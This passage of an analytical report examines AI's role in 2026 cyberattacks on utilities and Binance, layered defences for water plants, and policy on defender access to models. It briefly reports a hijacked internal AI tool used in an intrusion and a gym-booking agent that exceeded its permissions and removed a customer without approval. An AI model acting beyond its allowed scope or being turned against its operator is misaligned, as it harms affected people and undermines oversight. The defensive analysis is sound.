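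About two weeks before the advisory, dozens of water utilities in at least 12 states had reported intrusions into their controllers, allegedly by Iranian hackers. Some of the intrusions caused small physical disruptions. According to Sabin, the hackers affected the water pressure in some towns, and officials told residents to boil their water as a precaution.

CBINEWS reported on August 17 that there was no evidence of AI in the water attacks. Most of the victims were small communities with badly protected equipment. Chris Inglis, a former US national cyber director, blamed decades of postponed maintenance and said the attackers had used weaknesses known for years. But the advisory came out on August 19, and Sabin reports that the Siemens devices played a key part in the water attacks, so the attackers may have used AI. Nobody has shown that they did, and they could have exploited such old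 weaknesses without it.

Britain may have suffered a related attack. The Telegraph reported that hackers backed by Iran had broken into a power plant, which then shut down for four days with no effect on the wider supply. Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Sabin he had medium confidence that the same group was behind the American and British attacks. Important details are still missing, including the type of plant.

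### The Binance theft

In late October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. Within days, the FBI and the US Secret Service attributed the theft to a North Korean group (Greig, 2026, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). This is the firmest attribution among the recent cases discussed here, although the agencies haven't published all their evidence.

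Binance is less essential than a bank or a payment network, and the harm was mostly financial. Binance said it had replenished 98% of the affected assets by October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026). Presumably Binance bore most of the loss, rather than its customers. If the attackers had stolen this much from a firm that couldn't replace it, the losses might have spread to other companies.

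The attack on Binance began in June. Binance says the hackers used fake job interviews, and that on October 20 they used one of its internal AI tools to help reach two more engineers' computers (Yonhap, *Binance says fake job interviews, AI tool used in $6 bln theft*, 2026). Binance has since rebuilt the affected systems and cancelled the engineers' old credentials (Cabral, *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used*, 2026). It has not said what model the tool ran on.

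Ori Segal, who runs the security firm Cybore, argues that the victim's AI was the only new thing about the attack. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, he goes through the other steps and concludes that "none of it required a model". His company sells software that spots suspicious behaviour in video calls, so fake interviews increase demand for its product. But he plays down the kind of threat that many of his competitors sell protection against, and his argument is consistent with Binance's account.

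Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research their targets and deceive people. This doesn't contradict Segal, since the thieves could have used AI to prepare the interviews even if they didn't need it. North Korean groups were stealing cryptocurrency long before these models existed. The experts were also describing what the hackers generally do, so their belief is only indirect evidence about this theft.

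The hijacked tool is probably the part of the case most relevant to a utility. A power company that gives an internal agent access to its engineers' machines may also give that access to anyone who takes over the agent. The attacker doesn't need their own model, open or closed. Safeguards against making dangerous software may not help if each request looks like ordinary office work.

### Is knowing the machinery still the main barrier?

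The attacks that most affected physical equipment in 2026 had no known connection to AI. Around the start of September, saboteurs attacked two electrical substations in Germany. Machine's *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a wiki. Humans attacked the power grid* (2026) reports that the first attack, in Brandenburg, briefly shut down one generating unit. The second, near Cologne, disconnected five units with a combined capacity of 4,200 megawatts. Investigators had not identified the attackers or established whether the attacks were connected.

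The wider German supply stayed stable. In Spain in 2025, a smaller loss led to a national blackout because the grid was already unstable. An attacker who wants to cause a cascade therefore has to know how to disconnect a power plant and also know the condition of the whole grid at that moment, or be lucky with the timing.

Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* makes a similar argument about digital attacks, based on a survey by the security company Kaspersky of about 40 incidents at industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary theft or extortion and never reached machinery. Kaspersky's researchers describe many attempts on industrial equipment as "timid, lazy, or clumsy".

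Two cases from Israel show how much it matters whether an attacker understands the machinery. At a food producer, an intruder who understood refrigeration destroyed the compressors, and engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. The company that responded to the attack attributes it to a group directed by the Iranian state. In the other case, someone who knew too little about the machinery to damage it wrote malicious software to sabotage water treatment plants. An error made the program delete itself before it did anything, and the parts that were supposed to operate the equipment were unfinished.

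Two cases can't prove a general rule, and the second attacker failed partly because of bad programming, which AI is good at fixing. A model might have found the error quickly and finished the missing parts, although the attacker would still have needed to know what would harm a particular plant.

John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, argues that this knowledge is no longer scarce. In remarks reported by CBINEWS, he says that industrial systems used to be protected because few people understood them, but an attacker can now have an agent learn the systems and do the work. He expects less capable groups to gain abilities that only the most capable states used to have.

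Help Net Security sees the beginning of this in Monterrey, where Claude recognised an industrial system and explained its importance to an attacker who had not known it was there, and calls it "exactly the ingredient" that such attackers have lacked. That overstates the case, because recognising a product from its public documentation is much easier than knowing which change to a plant's settings would ruin a pump or make water unsafe. Claude never got far enough to be tested on knowledge of such changes. The tests by Frenos suggest that some models can supply more of that knowledge on paper.

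Models will probably lower the barrier unevenly. They can already pass on much of what is in public manuals. But knowledge of a particular plant, such as which safety device is out of order or how long a tank takes to empty, is mostly in the operator's records and its staff's memory. An intruder can steal the records and give them to a model, which makes a breach of the office network more dangerous than before. Kaspersky also expects attackers to benefit eventually from the problems that industrial firms submit to public models, but there is no known case of this yet.

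### How much of this involves open-weight models?

Of the six cases in which AI played a part, two involved closed models, one involved an open-weight model hosted by its developer, and three involved models that nobody has publicly identified. None is known to have involved a model running on the attacker's own machines. OECD's *Chinese Hackers Double Cyberattacks Using DeepSeek AI* (2026) summarises research that found Chinese hackers had more than doubled their attacks with DeepSeek's help. But it reports that the hackers also used Claude Code and ChatGPT, and more attempts may not mean more successful attacks.

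The record probably understates the use of open-weight models, because attacks that use a downloaded copy are hard to trace. In the Monterrey and Zhuhai cases, investigators identified the models from the attackers' files. Careful attackers don't leave such files behind, so the public cases probably over-represent careless attackers.

Most of the cases also predate the strongest open-weight models. The Monterrey intrusion ended about four months before GLM-5.2 came out, and an attacker who wanted the most capable help that winter had good reason to choose a closed model. Inglis thinks people should worry less about the most advanced models than about those already widely available. He was commenting on a program that University of Toronto researchers built with an open-weight model from 2025 and that spread by itself through a test network. Nobody has reported a similar program in a real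 utility.

The two best-documented intrusions by AI agents used closed models and went ahead despite the developers' monitoring. Keeping every model's weights private would not have prevented either intrusion or helped a water company whose controllers were open to anyone who found them.

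## How can operators keep a digital failure from becoming a physical one?

A wrong command does physical harm only if it reaches a machine, the machine carries it out and nobody corrects the result in time. Operators can step in at each of these points, and many of the measures work no matter who or what sent the command.

Imagine a small town's water plant, where a PLC runs the pump that adds disinfectant. The PLC receives a command to add ten times the normal dose. The sender might be an intruder with a downloaded model, or an AI agent that the utility uses to save chemicals and that has misplaced a decimal point. Seven layers of protection could stop the command or limit its effects:

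| Layer | Intruder's command | The utility's own agent |
|---|---|---|
| Controller off the public internet | Closes the most direct route | No effect, since the agent is already inside |
| Strong logins | Stop an intruder without valid credentials | No effect if the agent has a login |
| Office and plant separated | Stops an intruder who is in the office network | Stops an agent that runs in the office network |
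| Limits on commands | Controller rejects the dose | Same |
| Independent safety system | Shuts off the pump | Same |
| Manual operation | Staff take over the dosing | Same |
| Tested recovery | Staff restore the correct settings | Same |

### Taking controllers off the public internet

Anyone can try to connect to a controller that has a public internet address. Staff still need remote access, so FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026) recommends a gateway, a guarded computer that checks each user and passes on approved connections. The controller then accepts connections only from known machines. An intruder scanning the internet would find no controller in the town to send the command to. The gateway would also block another company's stray agent.

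*CISA Warns Water Utilities* (Paganini, 2026) reports that many of the controllers hackers reached in American water systems in July 2026 were connected directly to cellular modems, with no firewall or gateway in between. Utilities use these modems at remote pumps and tanks. CISA warns that suppliers and contractors also install them, so even a well-run utility should check for connections it has no record of.

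The number of exposed controllers has fallen slowly. Forescout, a security company, found 7,814 exposed Rockwell Automation controllers in March 2020 and 4,169 in June 2026, a drop of 47%. Censys' *CISA Alert* (2026) counted 4,148 exposed Rockwell devices on July 30, including 2,945 in the United States. Censys had found 5,219 in April, according to *Censys finds 5,219 devices exposed to attacks by Iranian APTs* (Paganini, 2026). In August, after the attacks, CyberScoop reported a scan that found 2,844 in the United States, slightly fewer than in July.

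These counts are rough. *Why Every Published Count of Exposed Rockwell PLCs Differs* (2026), from WaterISAC, a group that shares security information among water utilities, explains that some counts treat one site with several addresses as several devices. Others include modems, or decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers. The lowest American count was about 1,512. Devices also go offline and come back, so a utility that finds nothing in a single scan may still be exposed.

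Industrial equipment as a whole shows no clear drop in internet exposure. Umbelino (2026), in *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure*, describes the counts as flat despite years of warnings, and Geller (2026), in *Internet exposure of AI tools, ICS devices continues to grow*, reports that hacking campaigns have made little difference. Part of the reason may be that the owners are hard to reach. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) reports that about 70% of roughly 134,000 exposed industrial systems are on consumer and mobile networks, where the registration details often lead to the phone company. More public warnings will probably achieve little with these owners unless phone companies help pass them on.

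### Logins and the barrier between office and plant

A strong login keeps out an intruder who finds the gateway. It combines a unique password with a second proof of identity, such as a code from a separate device. Many old controllers can't check a second proof, but the gateway in front of them can.

Logins help with AI agents only if each agent has its own. If the town's dosing agent uses an engineer's login, it can do everything the engineer can, and if it sets a wrong dose, the change will appear in the plant's records under the engineer's name. CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate advise operators to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of people and other machines.

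The barrier between IT and OT is usually a firewall that allows only a short list of connections, often with a buffer network in the middle. If the intruder or the agent were in the office network, the barrier would stop the bad command. Dubber and Lazar want further barriers inside and between facilities, so that someone who gets into a water treatment controller cannot move on to the power supply. In the town, this could mean keeping the dosing equipment on a separate network from the pumps that fill the water tower.

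AI makes the barrier harder to maintain because it needs data from the plant. The two agencies propose that the plant send its readings out without giving the AI a lasting connection back in. The town's agent could then study the disinfectant levels and recommend a dose, but somebody at the plant would have to enter it. This protects the plant well against a faulty agent, but it sacrifices some of the speed and labour savings that made the agent attractive.

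Harry Thomas of Frenos told Cybersecurity Dive that utilities should look for places where a single stolen login, supplier connection or modem would bypass several layers of defense. Shared suppliers add to the risk. According to the FBI and EPA, contractors had set up similar networks for several of the July victims, which may have let the attackers reuse what worked on one customer against others. An agent that a contractor installs for all its customers could spread an error in the same way.

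### Limiting what a command can do

The controller's program can reject a dangerous setting. If the town's PLC accepts only doses between half and twice the normal amount, it will reject the tenfold dose from either sender. The program can also limit how quickly a setting changes. If the dose can rise by no more than 5% of its normal level each hour, it will take at least 20 hours to double, which gives staff a good chance of noticing.

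Such limits are useful only if the sender can't remove them. Many controllers have a physical key switch, and the FBI and EPA advise keeping it in the "run" position, which blocks changes to the program. Staff should check the program before they turn the key, because otherwise they could leave a tampered program in place. The drawback is that somebody may have to drive to the site for every software update.

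A limit also can't block every bad command, because an intruder or a confused agent could choose a harmful value within the permitted range. And limits on single machines can't stop ten agents from starting ten pumps in the same second and tripping the site's power supply.

### What governments advise about AI in the plant

On December 3, 2025, the NSA and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, published guidance on AI in operational technology (NSA, 2025). They advise operators to keep a person involved when AI controls equipment, and to decide in advance how poor the AI's results may become before the plant returns to conventional automation or manual control. Operators should also know how to bypass the AI and include its failure in their emergency plans.

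For the town, this could mean that the agent loses control of the pump whenever the measured disinfectant level leaves a set range, and the PLC returns to a fixed dosing rule. Staff would need to keep practising without the agent and checking its results independently, for example with a separate instrument. The agencies also suggest asking suppliers whether a product works without a constant internet connection and whether the operator can switch off its AI features.

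The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2026) and its partners in the other Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) published broader guidance on AI agents on May 1, 2026. It is stricter in one respect, since it advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access to critical systems. By that standard, the town should not have let an agent control the dose at all.

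The guidance also says that the people who design or run the system should decide when an agent needs permission, since an agent that judges for itself which actions are risky could judge wrongly. Agents should not take high-impact actions without human approval. Each should have the least access its task requires, with temporary credentials for sensitive actions. An agent should stop and ask when it is uncertain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency until security practices mature.

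An AI assistant booking gym classes in Australia reserved places outside the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list, according to GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026). The user had not approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it. A gym can put the customer back on the list, but a water company cannot reverse a wrong chemical dose, so it has to rely much more on approving an agent's actions beforehand.

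The May guidance suggests that several agents could jointly approve moderately risky actions, but agents that run on the same model may all make the same mistake. "Low-risk" is also open to interpretation, since even agents that only give advice, like California's, can miss something serious. Human approval is too slow for failures like the Iberian blackout. Both documents list good practices without measuring how much each one reduces accidents.

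### Equipment that nobody can patch

A compensating control is a substitute protection for equipment that an operator cannot fix properly. Suppose the town's PLC has a known flaw that the utility can't patch, either because the manufacturer no longer issues updates or because installing one would mean stopping treatment. The utility can put the PLC behind a gateway that accepts connections from only one engineering computer, keep the key switch in "run", and set an alarm to sound if any other machine tries to connect. The flaw remains, but an attacker has to get through the gateway to exploit it.

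Installing patches promptly leaves a large share of the security flaws in US water equipment open, because no fix exists for them. *42% of security flaws found across US water equipment have no fix* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that the total number of flaws is nearly twice what federal records show. The 42% is a share of flaws, not devices, so it doesn't show how many utilities have unfixable equipment. Some of the flaws may also be hard to exploit in practice.

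Compensating controls such as gateways matter more as open-weight models get better at turning published fixes into attacks, because a gateway may take only days to install and often doesn't interrupt the physical process. A gateway can also slow or block a flood of requests from malfunctioning agents, which a security patch usually wouldn't do.

If a temporary measure becomes permanent, the PLC keeps its flaw, and one forgotten modem behind the gateway would expose it again. The FBI and EPA therefore want operators to pair compensating controls with a firm date for retiring the device, and to keep a list of everything that will lose its manufacturer's support within the next 12 months.

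### Safety systems that work without the controller

In July, US agencies warned that hackers had altered controllers' software in ways that could let equipment become unsafe without alerting anyone. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes the warning that "operators see normal displays" when this happens. A faulty agent could similarly keep staff from noticing and correcting a problem, by accident, if it both set the dose and summarised the readings for them.

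An independent safety system has its own sensor, simple logic and way to stop the machine. In the town, a second instrument could measure disinfectant in the treated water and cut power to the dosing pump if the concentration exceeds a fixed limit. It should have no network connection and share no parts with the PLC, since a wrong reading from a shared sensor can affect both systems.

Physical limits are simpler still. If the pump can deliver at most twice the normal dose, a command for ten times the normal dose cannot succeed. A small chemical tank that staff refill each day also caps the total amount added. These limits work without anyone detecting the error, whether the cause is an attack, an agent or a tired employee. But the town may need a larger dose than they allow when the river is unusually dirty.

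Safety systems can also cause problems. One that trips too easily will stop treatment for no reason, and in Spain, protection systems that disconnected generators helped bring down the grid. Engineers have to choose settings that protect both the machine and the wider service, then test those settings together.

### Running the plant by hand

Manual operation works if staff can act before the process runs out of slack. Service continues when

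time to notice + time to take over < time until harm

If a pump stops and the tower it feeds holds ten hours' supply, a crew that needs two hours to notice and one hour to start the pump by hand has seven hours to spare. A tenfold dose of a treatment chemical leaves much less time, perhaps only as long as the water takes to leave the plant, so manual operation is a poor substitute for a safety system in that case.

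The calculation changes when many sites fail together. Suppose the utility has ten such pumps and towers but only one crew, which needs an hour to restore each pump. The crew restores the eighth pump after ten hours, just in time, but the last two towers run dry. A swarm of agents with the same fault could cause this kind of failure, as could an attacker who uses AI to strike many sites at once. A utility that has tested manual control at one site therefore can't assume it could control all of its sites manually at the same time.

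The July attacks provide some evidence that manual operation helps. Two New Jersey utilities lost remote control of equipment, but their staff quickly switched to manual operation and customers noticed nothing, a state official told Cybersecurity Dive. In Clayton County, Georgia, an attack briefly disrupted the control systems. Officials told residents to boil their water and restored service within a few hours. Some utilities elsewhere lost water pressure or had flooding. The FBI and EPA found that the harm depended on whether a utility could switch to manual operation, the type of controller, and what it was controlling, so these cases can't show how much manual operation helped by itself.

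Dubber and Lazar make the fullest case for this kind of backup, which they call analogue resilience. They want local controls that people can operate when the network is down or untrustworthy, along with paper copies of critical records, manual signalling and recovery plans that need no computer. Their reason is that an autonomous cyber-weapon might copy itself so widely that defenders could never be sure they had removed it. Such a weapon remains hypothetical, but the argument also holds for ordinary intrusions, because a handwheel on a valve works whatever has happened to the software.

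Dubber and Lazar propose keeping manual control in reserve rather than using it every day. Daily manual operation would be expensive. If ten sites each needed two half-hour visits a day, the work would take 70 hours a week, or nearly two full-time jobs. The town would also lose the savings in energy and chemicals that come from constant automatic adjustment. Keeping manual control in reserve costs less, but the utility still has to maintain valves and gauges it rarely uses and pay staff to practise. Dubber and Lazar say cost, complexity and misplaced confidence in digital defences have kept many operators from doing this.

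Small utilities feel these costs most. In SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms*, David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd says they lack the right resources and are slower to respond to attacks. The American Water Works Association asked Congress in August for support that it says utilities "have long needed" (AWWA, 2026). New York State offered $9 million in grants for work such as risk assessments, firewalls and network separation. If the average grant were $100,000, that would help 90 utilities, but they would still need someone to maintain the firewalls after the grants were spent.

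### Restoring the system

Staff can run a plant by hand while the controls are repaired. ASIS International's *OT Experts Call For More Controls* credits staff at the Minnesota plants with quickly isolating the affected systems in July. Once the town has isolated its PLC, it can reload a saved copy of the program and restore the correct dose.

The backup copy has to be trustworthy, because an intruder may have changed the program months earlier, in which case the latest backup contains the change too. The FBI and EPA tell utilities to check backups before restoring them and to examine connected modems and workstations. Keeping several dated copies offline makes it easier to find a clean one, and staff can compare the copies with a printed list of normal settings.

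After an agent's error, the town would have to withdraw the agent's access before restoring the dose, or the agent might make the same change again. It would also need to restart equipment in stages to avoid a rush to reconnect like the one that prolonged Amazon's outage in 2025. Rehearsing on spare equipment would show whether the backup loads and how long the work takes, so the utility could judge whether its tower holds enough water to last through the recovery.

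### Is basic security enough against faster attackers?

Basic protections can keep a digital failure from becoming a physical one, and the July attacks are the strongest evidence. Forescout says the attackers could have caused the reported effects without exploiting any software flaw, so a gateway and good passwords might have stopped most of them. Greig reported that US agencies recommended isolating controllers, installing patches and monitoring for intruders even in their August warning about AI-written attack software. In Monterrey, ordinary protections kept an attacker using Claude out of the plant.

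Some basic measures work no matter how fast the attacker is. A model that writes attack software in an hour instead of a week still can't connect to a controller that has no route to the internet, turn a physical key or make a small pump deliver a large dose. Physical processes also take time, so a water tower with ten hours' supply still takes ten hours to empty.

Patching and detection, by contrast, require the defender to act faster than the attacker. Faster attackers also make brief lapses more dangerous. Suppose a contractor leaves a modem exposed for one week. An attacker who checks each address once every ten weeks has about a one-in-ten chance of finding it, while one who checks daily is almost certain to find it.

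The larger problem is that many operators lack basic protections and don't know it. Brian Proctor of Frenos pointed out to Greig that, according to the agencies' advisory, most users of exposed controllers don't know they are exposed because a supplier created the exposure. He advises operators to plan for losing control of a PLC. The effects of the July attacks were mild enough to encourage complacency. SecureWorld reports that CISA saw no significant disruption to water service, although CISA mentions boil-water notices and long periods of manual operation. Both can be true if "significant" means more than a few hours of disruption in some towns.

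Basic security also protects less against a utility's own agents, which already have valid logins and are inside the network. An operator that keeps AI out of its control systems can get most of its protection from closing off access, but one that lets agents change settings also needs the limits, safety systems and trained staff, and has to pay for them out of whatever the agents save.

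## Does giving defenders better AI offset what attackers gain?

A model that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so it matters who gets it first. Developers of the strongest closed models therefore give vetted defenders early access, hoping they will repair the worst flaws before attackers can find them with open-weight models. This strategy works only if defenders finish those repairs before attackers get a comparable model.

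In August 2026, about four months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the open-weight model GLM-5.3 matched part of its ability. Anthropic had predicted in June that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

### Who gets early access

Anthropic began Project Glasswing on April 7 by giving Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public, to about 50 partners, mostly organisations that build or maintain widely used software. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries in June, including some in power and water. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements. Anthropic chose organisations whose code could cause a catastrophe if attacked, and estimated that for most of them, an attack could affect over 100 million people. An attack on a small town's water company would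 affect far fewer, but the company would benefit if the maker of its control software took part.

OpenAI's programme targets such utilities more directly. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*, published on September 3, OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access to its cybersecurity models and products, training, technical support and partnerships. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* lists water systems, electricity providers, local governments and regional banks among those eligible in the United States. OpenAI is also working with more than 35 technology and security firms to build its models into their products. Some of the $1 billion will be OpenAI's own services, which probably cost the company less to provide than their list price.

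In October, Anthropic started a programme that reaches utilities through the companies that already protect them. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) names 11 founding partners, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. The partners get Anthropic's models, on-site engineers and threat research to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. Anthropic did not say whether they pay for the models. It calls the first group small and concedes that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", according to *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure* (Johnson, 2026).

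Anthropic offers American state, local, tribal and territorial governments up to $15 million in total in credits for using Claude. The news site StateScoop reports that smaller governments can apply for up to $100,000 each, so the money would cover 150 of them if each received the maximum. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three levels of access that individual security professionals can apply for if the ordinary versions of Claude would block most of their work.

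### The open letter of August 27

A week before OpenAI announced its $1 billion, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, warned that defenders had only months to prepare for a wave of AI-enabled attacks. Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, contains requests for four groups:

- Every organisation should treat security as an immediate priority for its leaders, fix its most dangerous weaknesses and check that the fixes work. Where a patch would interrupt an essential service, it should use compensating controls.
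- Security and technology companies should make AI tools that infrastructure operators can afford and use, help install them, and share what they learn about attacks.
- Governments should coordinate defence, pay for it where essential services cannot, widen trusted access to capable models and impose costs on attackers.
- Leading AI companies should provide access, money, training and practical help, and make AI agents traceable to someone accountable.

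The AI and security companies that signed the letter would profit from much of its advice, since it urges governments to pay for defence and utilities to adopt AI. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* points out that the signatories made no commitments and set no deadlines. But telecoms and financial companies, which are potential victims, also signed. Some of the advice, such as stricter logins and fewer permissions, would be sensible even if utilities bought no AI products. The commercial interest is more a reason to doubt the letter's emphasis on AI than the threat itself, which US agencies had described independently a week earlier.

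### Finding flaws is faster than fixing them

The partners in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software in about a month, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two Firefox versions earlier with an older Claude model.

Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code is free for anyone to use and often has only volunteers to maintain it. Repairs there have been much slower. Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, copied out the company's figures for May, and Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked its public ledger almost five months into the project:

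| | Possible flaws found | Reported to the projects | Known to be fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 22 | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Around the end of August | 26,153 | About 2,500 | 202 |

Most of the delay in fixing a flaw comes before the project hears about it. Someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge how serious it is, check that nobody has already fixed it and write a report. According to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Claude had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October 8, but people had reviewed only about 6,000 of them in six months. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take almost two years even if Claude found nothing new, while open-weight models have been catching up with leading closed models in months.

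The projects then have to write the fixes. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, and that some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

The ledger probably makes the situation look worse than it is. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and some of the 29,000 possible flaws will turn out to be harmless or not real. Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the projects' maintainers rated only 51.3% that way. He also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixes when the ledger listed 202. His employer, VulnCheck, sells competing information about software flaws, but anyone can check these numbers. The security writer Bruce Schneier was already suspicious in the spring, and in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* he complains that the company withholds the details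 and expects people to trust it. Anthropic has a good reason for withholding them, which is that publishing unfixed flaws would help attackers, but this leaves outsiders with little to check.

Companies can fix flaws faster in their own code because they don't have to persuade a stranger to do it. Anthropic's business customers used a publicly available Claude model to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. For open-source projects, the company now offers a free scanning service that sends reports without human review. The reports no longer wait for review at Anthropic, but maintainers have to check them instead. By May, reviewers had found that about one in ten of the serious flaws Claude reported were not real, and a volunteer with little time may start ignoring a source that is wrong that often.

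A patch protects nobody until users install it. Sabin notes that it is unclear how the partners in Anthropic's October programme will test and install fixes without disrupting utilities. The models can help write and test a patch, but a plant may have to wait for its next planned outage to install it. The most useful thing a model finds for a utility may be a forgotten modem or a shared password, because staff can often fix those in a day.

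Anthropic seems to accept much of this criticism. When it announced its October programme, it said Glasswing had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the risk enough (Anthropic, 2026).

### Does restricting the best models buy time?

*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, May 2026), a position paper, argues that coordinated systems of small open models already leave defenders no head start to protect, but its evidence does not show this. The revised version describes a complete system, built around a very small model, that found all nine flaws the researchers had planted in a short program. Without the hand-built parts, the same model could not trigger any of the nine flaws and identified the faulty lines for only two.

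Conventional tools had done nearly all the work. The researchers had also improved the system over five versions while testing it on the same nine flaws, so its perfect score is weak evidence of how it would perform on unfamiliar software. An attacker who could build such a system would already be an expert. Riegler and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They now call restrictions on models necessary but insufficient, and accept that restrictions give defenders some time.

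Stronger evidence comes from a separate project, in which researchers used a much larger open-weight model and an automated search for better software to run it with, and found ten unknown flaws in a widely used browser. The search occupied 192 graphics processors for a week. At $3 an hour each, they would cost just under $100,000, which a government or a large criminal group could easily pay. Another closed model matched Mythos Preview on the UK AI Security Institute's expert tasks by April 30, about three weeks after Glasswing began. Holding back a model achieves less when a competitor has a similar one, although that competitor can at least monitor its users.

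Uren (2026) argues in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that governments should prepare for everyone being able to run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer. He calls the attempt to keep such models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". His main example is a hacker of modest skill who broke into at least 14 companies with two closed models that were no longer the best available. The models' safeguards flagged only ten violations in over 1,000 sessions. This is good evidence that ordinary break-ins don't require the newest models, but delaying criminals' access to those models could still help, because even a few months can be enough to fix a browser or an online banking service.

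The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers, because defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software before releasing it. He expects attackers to avoid closed models because their use is monitored, but the attackers in Monterrey and in the 2025 espionage campaign used closed models anyway. The advantages he describes also belong mainly to large software companies. A water utility doesn't control the code in its pumps' controllers and may have nobody to run a scan.

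The disagreement is largely about whom a restriction delays. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) uses a mathematical model to compare releasing the weights, withholding them and giving defenders access first. The best option depends on how quickly attackers and defenders can each find a substitute, and how well they turn the AI's abilities into harm or protection. If both sides' delays are set to zero, giving defenders access first comes out best. Nobody has measured these delays well enough to say which case the real world resembles. The measured lags of several months suggest that withholding slows attackers somewhat, but it also slows every defender who isn't given access.

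### Hugging Face and the defenders left off the list

Hugging Face was one of those defenders in July, when it had to turn to GLM-5.2 after the break-in. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the safeguards on closed models blocked its security team's requests for help analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events, which contained real attack commands. The safeguards apparently couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone planning one.

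AI agents using GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines reconstructed the order of events, listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, and that no stolen credentials left its systems. It advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. The training organisation SANS also argues that defenders should have a working model ready, rather than rely on asking a provider for an exception during an attack.

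Hugging Face's business depends on sharing open models, so the story serves its interests. It did not publish a comparison that would show what GLM-5.2 missed. But it says the episode is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", which is more restrained than some later commentary.

Siddharth Yadav of ORF Middle East, part of the Indian think tank Observer Research Foundation, goes further. He argues that most countries will have to build their cyber defence on open models, because access to the best American ones is by invitation and nobody can predict who will be attacked next. A hospital in Nairobi or Jakarta would have to manage with whatever is publicly available. He wants countries to fund their own open-weight models and share the work of testing them. (Yadav also identifies the model that refused to help as Anthropic's Fable 5, but Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging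 Face did not name it.)

His point about unpredictable victims is strong, since Hugging Face had no special access when it was attacked. OpenAI has made some exceptions abroad, and in September it offered its programme to Ukraine's government to help protect civilian infrastructure. A country without that kind of relationship with the United States cannot count on the same offer during an emergency.

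Open-weight models are free to download, but *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) notes that they replace a provider's fees with the cost of computers, engineers and checking. A cheaper model can raise the total cost if more of its reports are wrong. Suppose checking a report costs $100. If a free model is right one time in ten, each real flaw costs $1,000 to confirm. With a model that costs $50 per report and is right nine times in ten, each real flaw costs about $167. This difference would matter most to a country short of security engineers. A free model may be good enough for reading through records after a break-in, a task GLM-5.2 did well.

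### The disclosures of October 2026

In October, software companies and researchers disclosed so many serious flaws that people in the industry began calling the month "Black October". Microsoft fixed a record 1,413 flaws in its monthly update (Kovacs, 2026, *Microsoft Patches Record 1,413 Vulnerabilities, Including Exploited Windows Zero-Day*). A week later, Oracle fixed 1,209, 95 of them critical (Kovacs, 2026, *Oracle Patches Over 1,200 Vulnerabilities With October 2026 CPU*).

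Kedrosky (2026), in *The Hackening Has Begun*, calculates that 5.2% of all critical flaws ever reported were disclosed in the first 24 days of October 2026, and that roughly half have been disclosed since the start of the year. Disclosures have been extraordinarily high all year, averaging about 5% of the all-time total each month, so October was less unusual than the first figure suggests.

Attacks have not risen nearly as fast. Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026), a review by a German IT specialist, finds that the month had an exceptional number of flaws compared with earlier months, but that attackers exploited about as many as usual. The security company Rapid7 found something similar for July to September, when it tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws, according to Pogorelec's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026). The article also reports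 that AI played an operational part in 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 followed. Investigators often cannot tell whether an attacker used AI, so the true share may be higher.

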